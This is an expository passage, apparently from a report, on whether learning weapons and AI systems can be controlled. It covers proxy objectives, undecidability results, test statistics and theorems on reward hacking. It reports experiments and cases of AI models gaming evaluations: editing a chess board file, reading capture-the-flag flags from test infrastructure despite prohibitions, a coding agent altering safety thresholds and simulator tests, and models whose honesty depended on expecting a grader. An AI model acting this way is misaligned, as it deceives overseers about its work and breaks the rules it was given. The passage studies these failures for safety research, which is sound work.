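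Researchers close to the TNO framework take this problem seriously. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) discuss "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. In one example, taken from Bostrom, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into smiles. Aliman and Kester think better psychology and methods of collecting people's judgements would help. They accept that an ethical goal function can only be an approximation, because nobody can ask people to evaluate every possible future.

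Their other 2019 paper recommends scoring how a result is reached as well as the result itself. If an unidentified boat enters a naval harbour, escorting it out and sinking it both remove it from the harbour. A function U(s′), which scores only the resulting state s′, may give both actions the same value if it leaves out the fate of the crew. A function U(s, a, s′) also takes into account the starting state s and the action a, so it can value the escort more highly. The TNO framework adopts this kind of function.

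Even a richer function has gaps, and Aliman and Kester (2019) point out in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* that an opponent can look for them. An attacker can deceive the sensors or, without interfering with them, create a situation that the function evaluates incorrectly, for example by exploiting its omission of something that matters to people. Aliman and Kester propose encoding more of the relevant knowledge, which narrows the gaps but doesn't show that none remain.

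Premise C can fail even when the formula is right. Suppose developers train a boat to find other vessels in a harbour where vessels usually gather near buoys. Steering towards buoys earns a high score there, so the boat may learn to seek buoys instead of vessels. In a harbour where the buoys mark empty water, it would then travel efficiently from buoy to buoy without finding any vessels. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The system acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. Researchers have produced such failures in experiments, along with many cases in which premise B fails.

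### Totschnig's objection to fixed goals

Some philosophers doubt that advanced machines would keep a fixed goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) disputes what he calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. On this view, the agent would never replace that goal, because doing so would make the agent less likely to achieve it. Totschnig replies that a goal's meaning and validity depend on the agent's understanding of the world, so the argument is wrong to treat the goal as separate from that understanding.

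Totschnig observes that people always state goals in terms of some theory of the world, and theories change. Someone who today received an order mentioning phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning materials released, would have to decide whether to follow the words or guess what the author would have wanted with modern knowledge. A machine that kept learning might likewise keep the wording of its goal but come to act on it in a way nobody expected.

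Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal is valid only if some value supports it, and would adopt only goals that fit the values it recognised. Such a machine might abandon a pointless goal, such as turning the universe into paper clips, but it might equally abandon the goal of serving people.

Totschnig limits the conclusion to future general intelligence and accepts that the systems of 2020 kept the goals their makers gave them. A self-driving car's model of the world covered only road traffic and did not change in operation, so nothing caused the meaning of its goal to shift. That is a good answer for a missile seeker or a vehicle recogniser. It is less complete for the general-purpose language models that armed forces now use, which have learned about many domains and often receive their tasks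 in words. Even with frozen parameters, a model may interpret "threat" differently after a new report enters its context. The model would then be misreading a goal that people set, which would not by itself show that it had adopted values of its own.

In her reply, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis disagrees with both sides. She points out that the finality argument assumes an agent can predict perfectly what its actions will do. No real agent can, so one might change its own objective by mistake. A system short of time might also take the first option that looks good enough rather than search for the best. On the other hand, a machine with one unchanging objective could still take up and drop many smaller goals, for example by making paper clips until there were enough and then making something else.

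Dennis also questions whether a machine must discover its own values, since people might impose them instead. For example, the robotics researcher Ronald Arkin has proposed an ethical governor that vetoes an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions using a symbolic version of the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Dennis leaves open whether people can specify their values accurately enough or make them impossible to change.

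For a weapon in service, premise A does not have to depend on what a rational agent would choose, because engineers can store the goal function where the machine's software has no permission to alter it and protect it against outsiders. Elands and colleagues suggest secure communication technology such as blockchain for this purpose. Aliman and Kester also call the function's security essential, because malicious people might modify it during deployment.

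The meaning of a formula's terms can change even when the formula is protected, and here Totschnig's point applies to ordinary software. If a goal function rewards stopping armed vehicles, a learned recogniser may determine which vehicles count as armed. Retraining that recogniser can change what the machine pursues without changing the formula. Premise A therefore has to cover the software that measures the score as well as the score itself.

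### A patrol boat with the wrong score

The difference between limiting a machine's objective and limiting its behaviour shows up in a small invented example. A navy wants an unmanned boat to patrol a harbour and check the vessels in it. The developers award one point for each vessel identification and deduct a tenth of a point for each mile sailed, to save fuel:

score = N − 0.1d

where N is the number of identifications and d the distance in miles. They expect the boat to tour the harbour. In simulation, however, the software finds two behaviours that score better.

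| Behaviour | Identifications | Miles | Score | Inside the harbour? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Intended patrol | 12 | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Circling one ferry | 30 | 5 | 29.5 | Yes |
| Working a shipping lane at sea | 60 | 100 | 50 | No |

The ferry counts again each time the boat identifies it, so staying beside it earns a much higher score than looking for other vessels, and the shipping lane earns a higher score still. Premise A holds because nobody has altered the formula, and premise C holds because the boat pursues exactly the score it was given. The developers used the number of identifications as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the security they wanted, but it was a bad one.

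A deduction for leaving the harbour would have the same weakness as the drone's penalty for entering a no-fly zone. Deducting 25 points would lower the score for a trip to the shipping lane to 25 and keep the boat in the harbour, but only while the lane stayed that quiet. On a day with 70 identifications, the trip would score 70 − 10 − 25 = 35, and the boat would leave again.

A perimeter works differently. It removes every route that leaves the harbour from the set the boat may choose from, however many points the route would earn. If S is the set of permitted behaviours and J(x) the score of behaviour x, the boat now has to

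maximise J(x), with x in S.

Traffic in the shipping lane no longer matters. If separate software enforces the perimeter, a method engineers call run-time assurance, the limit can also hold when someone has tampered with the formula or the boat has learned to chase buoys.

But the perimeter only limits where the boat can do harm, and doesn't make it do its job. The boat can still circle the ferry without leaving the harbour, and with the shipping lane off limits, that is now the best way to meet its objective. Vessels at the far piers still go unchecked.

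To correct the boat's behaviour, the developers have to change the scoring. Suppose they count each vessel only once. Circling the ferry now earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, and the intended patrol still earns 8 if it finds twelve different vessels. But the boat could also wait at the harbour mouth, identify 20 passing vessels and sail only 2 miles, which would score 19.8 and leave the far piers unvisited. A second constraint, requiring the boat to pass every pier once per shift, would rule this out.

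An objective ranks actions but doesn't rule any out, which would take a constraint. If the developers added 100 points to every behaviour in the table, the boat would choose exactly as before, because the scores matter only relative to one another. It would choose even a very low-scoring behaviour if every alternative scored lower. Bostrom makes a related point about a hypothetical agent whose goal is to make just 32 paper clips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to check its work again and again, since every check makes success slightly more certain and the goal includes no penalty for doing so.

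Constraints also have drawbacks. Removing options can never raise the best available score and may lower it, so Elands and colleagues expected hard-coded "red lines" to produce less useful solutions in theory. The boat might need to cross its perimeter to avoid a collision, and if an enemy jams its navigation, it may cross without detecting that it has. Elands and colleagues nevertheless thought red lines would make machines easier to understand and trust. In their framework, commanders must respect the rules of engagement when they write the mission goal function, but building those rules into the machine as hard limits is optional. The reply can support a promise that certain things will not happen only if those limits are mandatory, because a fixed objective by itself just makes the machine prefer whatever scores higher.

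## What mathematics proves about prediction and limits

Critics of learning weapons can cite proofs that no general method predicts what every program will do, while defenders can cite statistical theorems that use a record of tests without failures to set an upper limit on the failure rate. Other theorems give conditions under which a system with a fixed objective can score higher on that objective but produce a worse result.

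### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, for instance by endlessly repeating the same two instructions. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Computer scientists therefore call the halting problem undecidable.

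The proof starts by assuming that such a procedure, H, exists. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H's output is "finishes" and stops if the output is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is wrong in either case, so no such procedure can exist.

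In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs compute. Under Rice's theorem, if what some programs compute has a certain property and what others compute lacks it, no procedure can decide for every program which is the case. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the simple example of adding 1 to any number the program receives. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which applies the theorem to advanced AI, reproduces the standard proof. For this example, the proof starts with a program that may or may not finish and builds a new program that first runs the old one, then adds 1 to its own input. The new program adds 1 only if the old one finishes, so a general test for adding 1 would also solve the halting problem.

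### The containment argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. They consider a procedure that would determine, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people. To make the task easier, they assume that people can state perfectly reliable control strategies in code. They then construct a program that runs a second program and harms people if and only if the second one finishes. A general test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

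That result covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to a particular machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act.

The argument does not depend on learning, since the program in the proof performs two steps in a fixed order and never changes. No general procedure exists for checking hand-written programs either, so the theorem is no reason to trust a hand-programmed weapon more than a learned one.

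The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), after press reports had presented the original paper as a proof that safe AI is impossible. CSER points out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, and that engineers have proved an operating system correct. Similarly, mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

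Proofs of this kind are possible even when part of the program learns. Suppose the last step in a boat's steering software limits every rudder command to between −30 and 30 degrees. If no command can bypass that step, an engineer can prove that the software will never command a larger rudder angle, whatever the network that produces the commands has learned or will learn. The proof covers only the commands, so it does not rule out a damaged rudder jamming.

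Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such proofs work for restricted programs and mention train scheduling as a use. They object that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and poverty. That may be true, but a missile seeker has a much narrower job.

Real computers also have limited memory, unlike the idealised ones in the theorem. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. The halting problem for that computer can therefore be solved in principle, though 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A typical frozen image recogniser performs a fixed number of calculations on each picture, so it always finishes, and testers could in theory run it on every possible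 picture. But a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms. Checking them all one by one would take too much computation, so engineers reduce the work for particular networks by proving facts about whole ranges of inputs at once.

According to Alfonseca and colleagues, any practical test for harm will make some errors. But the errors do not have to be dangerous. A cautious checker can approve only programs that it can prove harmless and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because it concerns one that is right about every program. A ministry buying weapons can accept a checker that rejects some safe designs.

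### When the weapon has to judge software

The halting problem is more relevant if a weapon's task is to judge unknown programs. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine terrorists who tamper with self-driving cars and crash convoys. The army sends autonomous drones to land on suspicious vehicles and read their software. A drone must use deadly force if, and only if, the software is malicious. All the information is available and one choice is clearly right, but no program can make that choice correctly in every case. This is true even if every inspected program is guaranteed to finish quickly, because the drone would have to know whether any of infinitely many inputs could trigger the malicious instruction.

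Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers the worst case, and that the cases in which a weapon fails may be rare and artificial. They would prefer that nobody developed such weapons. If states do so anyway, the researchers want producers to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They also worry that a government might excuse a war crime as a "provably unavoidable" exception.

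Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a similar lesson for AI in general. Since nobody can test an arbitrary finished model for alignment, they want developers to build guarantees into the system's architecture that it is aligned and that it always halts. Both proposals treat undecidability as a reason to use only designs that people can prove things about. That condition is demanding for a weapon that learns, but it does not imply that control is impossible.

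### Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than people, even knowing its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. A person who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, but the system is by definition smarter than any person.

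This assumes that the person predicts without help. Someone who is bad at chess can still predict a chess program's next move by running a copy of it, with the same settings and any random numbers it uses. The argument also has little bearing on a vehicle recogniser or a missile seeker, which are not smarter than people overall. Like the halting problem, it has no special connection with learning. One of Yampolskiy's examples is Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess computer, which relied mainly on searching through possible moves.

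Yampolskiy also accepts that much remains predictable. Deep Blue's developers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Statistical prediction is still possible, and Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. The proof therefore concerns individual actions, not the range of effects. With a weapon, however, unlike in chess, the steps towards the aim can themselves do harm.

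### What a run of clean tests proves

Testers who cannot prove how a system will behave can still run trials. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.97%, of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A worse system would have an even smaller chance. So after 3,000 such trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. To get below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If there is a single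 failure, they need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The rule answers some of the worries about opacity well, because testers can apply it without knowing how the system works. It is equally valid for a neural network and a hand-written program. But the limit it gives depends on what testers count as a trial. If they fly 3,000 simulated missions over only 30 maps, and the system either always succeeds or always fails on a given map, they have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is about 10%.

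The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If one in twenty of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, as in the earlier vehicle recogniser example, the limit for fog alone rests on 150 trials and is about 2%. In a valley that is foggy half the time, the overall failure rate could then be about 1%, ten times the limit from the full test, without contradicting the results. The rule gives no limit for a condition that no trial included.

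An enemy can make failures more frequent by choosing the conditions. A system that fails on one input in 1,000 will fail every time if the enemy finds that input and can keep presenting it.

When a machine learns in the field, each update replaces the version that was tested. Testers could instead test the whole learning process by letting 3,000 copies learn and then act. The resulting limit would be valid only for copies that learn in service from the same kind of data as the test copies did.

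### A limit on errors in new conditions

Theory can also say something about conditions that differ from those of the test. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, such as "military vehicle" and "other". They proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Here h is the trained classifier, ε_S(h) its error rate in the old conditions and ε_T(h) its error rate in the new ones. The other two terms describe how the conditions differ:

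- *Shift (½d).* Any two classifiers of the same type disagree on some share of the old pictures and some share of the new ones. The shift is the largest difference between those shares that any pair of classifiers produces.
- *Joint error (λ).* Some classifier of this type does best in the two sets of conditions taken together. The joint error is the sum of its two error rates.

For example, suppose the trained recogniser misclassifies 2% of the old pictures and the shift is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the best common classifier misclassifies 1% of the old pictures and 2% of the new ones, so λ is 3%. The recogniser will misclassify at most 2 + 10 + 3 = 15% of pictures in the new conditions.

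The recogniser and the best common classifier disagree on an old picture only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most 2 + 1 = 3% of the time. The shift can raise their disagreement by at most 10 points, to 13%. The best common classifier misclassifies 2% of the new pictures, so the recogniser can misclassify at most 13 + 2 = 15% of them.

Engineers can estimate the shift without knowing what the new pictures show, by training a second program to tell old pictures from new ones. (Strictly, this program has to come from a somewhat richer class than the recogniser.) If the best such program gets 45% of each set wrong, little better than guessing, the shift is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45, or 10 points. If it gets only 5% of each wrong, the shift is 90 points and the limit is useless. Engineers still need pictures from the new conditions, which an army may not have before a war.

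The joint error is harder to estimate, because estimating it requires correct labels for the new pictures. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that a classifier may fail to transfer even when the measured shift is zero. This happens when an army starts moving troops in civilian lorries. Suppose the pictures look the same as before but the right answer has changed for 30% of them. Every classifier must be wrong about those pictures either before or after the change, so λ is at least 30%. A recogniser that was wrong about 2% of pictures before will now be wrong about at least 28%, and the program that compares old and new pictures will detect no change.

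The full theorem has a further term because engineers have only samples of pictures. This term grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled pictures from each set of conditions, it adds about 68 percentage points at 95% confidence, which would raise the limit in the example from 15% to 83%. Large neural networks generally have VC dimensions far above 1,000. The theorem therefore shows what transfer depends on, but rarely gives a number a weapons tester could use.

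### When a proxy can be gamed

The results so far concern errors at a task, but other theorems deal with premise B of the bounded-optimisation reply, that the objective captures what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it scores one policy above another that is truly better. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can never make the true result worse.

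The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 point for every room is also unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner. But a small change in what the owner wants can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 on the proxy and is worth 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen alone scores 1 and is worth 3.

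These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it may also act at random, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 1 point a day to the owner but scores 0 on the proxy. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, is worth an average of half a point a day and scores the same on the proxy, so the proxy favours the worse robot.

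Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a machine can choose among all policies, including those that act partly by chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The same holds if the machine considers only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that are nearly free of chance. Limiting what a machine can do doesn't solve the problem either, because the theorem also applies to the choices that remain, so the harbour patrol boat could still circle the ferry.

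The result is more favourable for a finite list of policies, because there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a complete copy of the true objective. The exception is a degenerate case that a 2026 paper on world models found and excluded. Designers still have to find such a proxy without a full statement of the true objective.

A hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to bad behaviour. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts even tiny differences and policies that training would never find. Their results also cover only systems with finitely many states and actions. Within those limits, they show that a fixed objective does not guarantee good behaviour, and they recommend validating a policy before deployment.

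*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition of hacking, which occurs only if training on a reasonable proxy makes the true result worse than it was under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. This definition makes guarantees easier to obtain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, the best policy for a proxy repaired with feedback does at least as well as the reference policy. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how good the reference policy was.

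### Pushing a proxy too far

Optimising a proxy may help up to a point and do harm beyond it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which raising the proxy score lowers the true score. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether a system reaches that range depends partly on how large the proxy's rare errors are.

Suppose a training algorithm scores 1,000 policies with a proxy for their true value, which runs from 0 to 10, and chooses the highest scorer. If the proxy is never off by more than 1 point, the best policy scores at least 9, so the chosen policy has a true value of at least 8. But if one worthless policy's score is 50 points too high, that policy wins. Searching more policies makes it more likely that one of them has such an error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* finds that when large errors are common enough, further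 optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) goes further and calls reward hacking inevitable whenever the evaluation measures fewer dimensions than the true objective has. It borrows from an economic model in which workers move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. The model predicts that a system will neglect whatever the score leaves out, such as the kitchen. But neglect does not always make things worse, since the proxy without the kitchen was unhackable as long as the robot could not choose actions at random.

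In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when over-optimisation becomes catastrophic. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. In their example, a coding agent at an electricity company has to reduce power cuts and pass simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could correct the objective after discovering either trick, but there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

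Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's wishes the objective must contain to be safe:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v, w)

Here v is the lowest acceptable true value, and w is roughly the value that results from maximising an objective unrelated to people's wishes. D measures how far apart v and w are, in bits. p is the agent's highest chance of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the possible environments. With v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

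That is very little data, so the theorem alone doesn't make safe objectives impractical. Marklund and colleagues expect complex environments to require far more, because describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. No one has measured these quantities for a weapon. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, though an extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover a goal function like TNO's, which scores actions as well as results, but that doesn't make such a function safe.

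The danger in this model comes from competence. An untrained robot falls over harmlessly, but a highly capable one rearranges the world to suit the wrong objective. The model requires only that some uninformed policy is harmless, such as staying on the ground, so it can apply even to an armed drone that would be dangerous if it acted at random. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent's optimisation is weak enough. This supports limiting capability as a means of control, and contradicts the idea that a fixed objective becomes safer as the machine gets better at pursuing it.

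### Planning with an imperfect model

A planning machine with a perfect objective can still choose badly if its model of the world is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a result for such models similar to that of Skalse and colleagues. If a machine can choose among all policies, and its model neither ranks them in their true order nor rates them all equal, the model will rank some worse policy above a better one. This applies to planners like TNO's and to policies trained in a simulator.

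The paper also calculates how far ahead a machine can plan before such mistakes become serious. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 point, and a mistake is serious if the model prefers one policy by more than ε points while the other is really better by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next step. There are no serious mistakes as long as the planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, is at most

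H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1, H is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001. To plan about ten times as far with the same guarantee, the machine needs a model about a hundred times as accurate. Engineers could use this to justify short planning horizons, but they would need a reliable figure for δ that covers the worst combination of situation and action, which an average over test flights does not.

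### What remains to be measured

The theorems on proxies prove that bad choices exist, but they do not show how often training leads to them. That depends on the training algorithm, the environment and the amount of optimisation, and Skalse and colleagues call for extensive experiments to find out.

Error rates also do not show what kind of error a system makes. Under the limit for new conditions, a missed tank and an ambulance mistaken for a tank each count as one error. The limit also does not distinguish a system that becomes confused in fog from one that competently seeks out the wrong thing, although the second may do more damage and be harder for an operator to notice.

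Finally, a failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose an army uses 1,000 identical drones every day, and each fails on average once in 1,000 days. One drone might fail each day, or all of them might fail on the same day about once every three years. The average is the same in both cases, so testers have to expose many copies to the same conditions to learn which pattern to expect.

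## Experiments in which systems met a fixed objective by unintended means

Researchers have measured how often trained systems game a fixed objective in computer games, in simulators and, most recently, in tests of language-model agents. Most of these experiments test premise B of the bounded-optimisation reply, that the objective captures what people want, and a few test premise A, that the objective stays fixed. People who work on language models usually call specification gaming "reward hacking" or "cheating".

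### Two older cases

In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

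DeepMind (2020) later attributed the failure to how the game awards points. Points along the way make a task easier to learn, but they can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest scheme of that kind, the boat gains points as it nears the finish and loses them as it moves away, so a full circle earns nothing. This remedy works only if the designers have chosen the right end result.

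Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such mistakes by writing nine flawed objectives for four simulated environments, training agents on them and scoring the agents on the true objectives. Some of the flawed objectives gave the right considerations the wrong weights, as if the developers of the harbour patrol boat had deducted too little for fuel. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one over too small an area. The true score fell in five of the nine cases but not in the other four, so a flawed objective does not always lead to a bad result. In four of the nine cases, agents with more capacity switched abruptly to a qualitatively different behaviour. A navy that tested a small version of its patrol software and then installed a larger one might therefore get no gradual warning.

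### Reasoning models and the rules of the task

In 2025, Palisade Research tested reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. It told them to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 won no games by normal play but hacked its environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. Because the models could not win by honest play, these percentages are weak evidence of how models behave on tasks they can do properly. They do show that telling a model to win did not ensure that it followed the rules of chess.

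Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises that models could often solve honestly. In each exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The study used three versions of the instructions, and its auditors checked all 1,518 runs individually. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own infrastructure. The models solved the task honestly in only 26.1% of those runs.

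Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the strictest version listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. A language model receives a written prohibition as part of its input and may or may not act on it. Removing the internet connection, a constraint of the kind the patrol boat needed, would have prevented every model from looking up a solution, whatever its instructions.

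Some models cheat even when they recognise the rules. In its cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its breaches as acceptable exceptions. AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

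The measured rate of cheating also depends on how testers look for it. AISI used another language model to review the records and regards its results as lower bounds, since the reviewer may have missed some cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presents its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. Kouremetis cites a NIST finding of cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. This is not directly comparable with the 37.1% figure, because 0.3% is a share of all logs and 37.1% is a share of passes, and NIST was reviewing older data collected for other purposes. But the gap is wide enough that a low rate from a single audit is weak evidence that cheating is rare.

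### Learning to please the grader

The CoastRunners boat had no concept of a score, whereas a language model has read about how developers train and grade language models. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, therefore distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model scores well through actions its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, in which it works out what would score well and acts accordingly. The boat only hacked its reward. A language model that seeks reward might behave exactly as its designers intended, as long as it expects someone to check. For instance, it might refrain from faking a test result only because it expects a grader to catch the fake.

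Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained both copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what the grader and the leadership preferred but not how any model had behaved, so the copies had no behaviour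 to imitate.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Copy trained to believe the grader rewards completion | Copy trained to believe the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, and so mostly went against what it believed the leadership wanted. One way to compare the rows is by odds, the chance of a broken promise divided by the chance of a kept one. If p is the rate in the first column of figures and q the rate in the second, the belief about the grader multiplies the odds by

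[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)].

That factor is about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so it did not learn to break promises from them. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its conduct, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it expected to score well.

The team found a similar trend in coding style. They taught copies that the grader preferred, for example, double quotation marks while users preferred single ones. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 followed the grader more, while their responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the team compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average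 of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

These versions of o3 were research snapshots, not the product OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues claim the effect only for the kinds of task they tested. The effect may also depend on the model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training, and did not find the effect. One small replication does not overturn the original result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

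Training a system in many different environments is an obvious remedy for gaming, since a trick that works in one should fail in the others. This should help against tricks like circling in a lagoon, but it may not help against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to become more common as training continues, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. Researchers have so far argued about such trends mostly in words. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test these arguments, with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

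Suppose developers run 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same environment, a trick that works only there can earn points in all of them. If the rounds are divided equally among 100 environments, the trick can earn points in only 10, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still earn points in all 1,000. Doing the task as intended also works in every environment, so variety alone does not favour it over reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about training in general, arguing that a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader scores as well as a model that shares the developers' intentions, so training does not penalise it.

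### Why some systems cheat more than others

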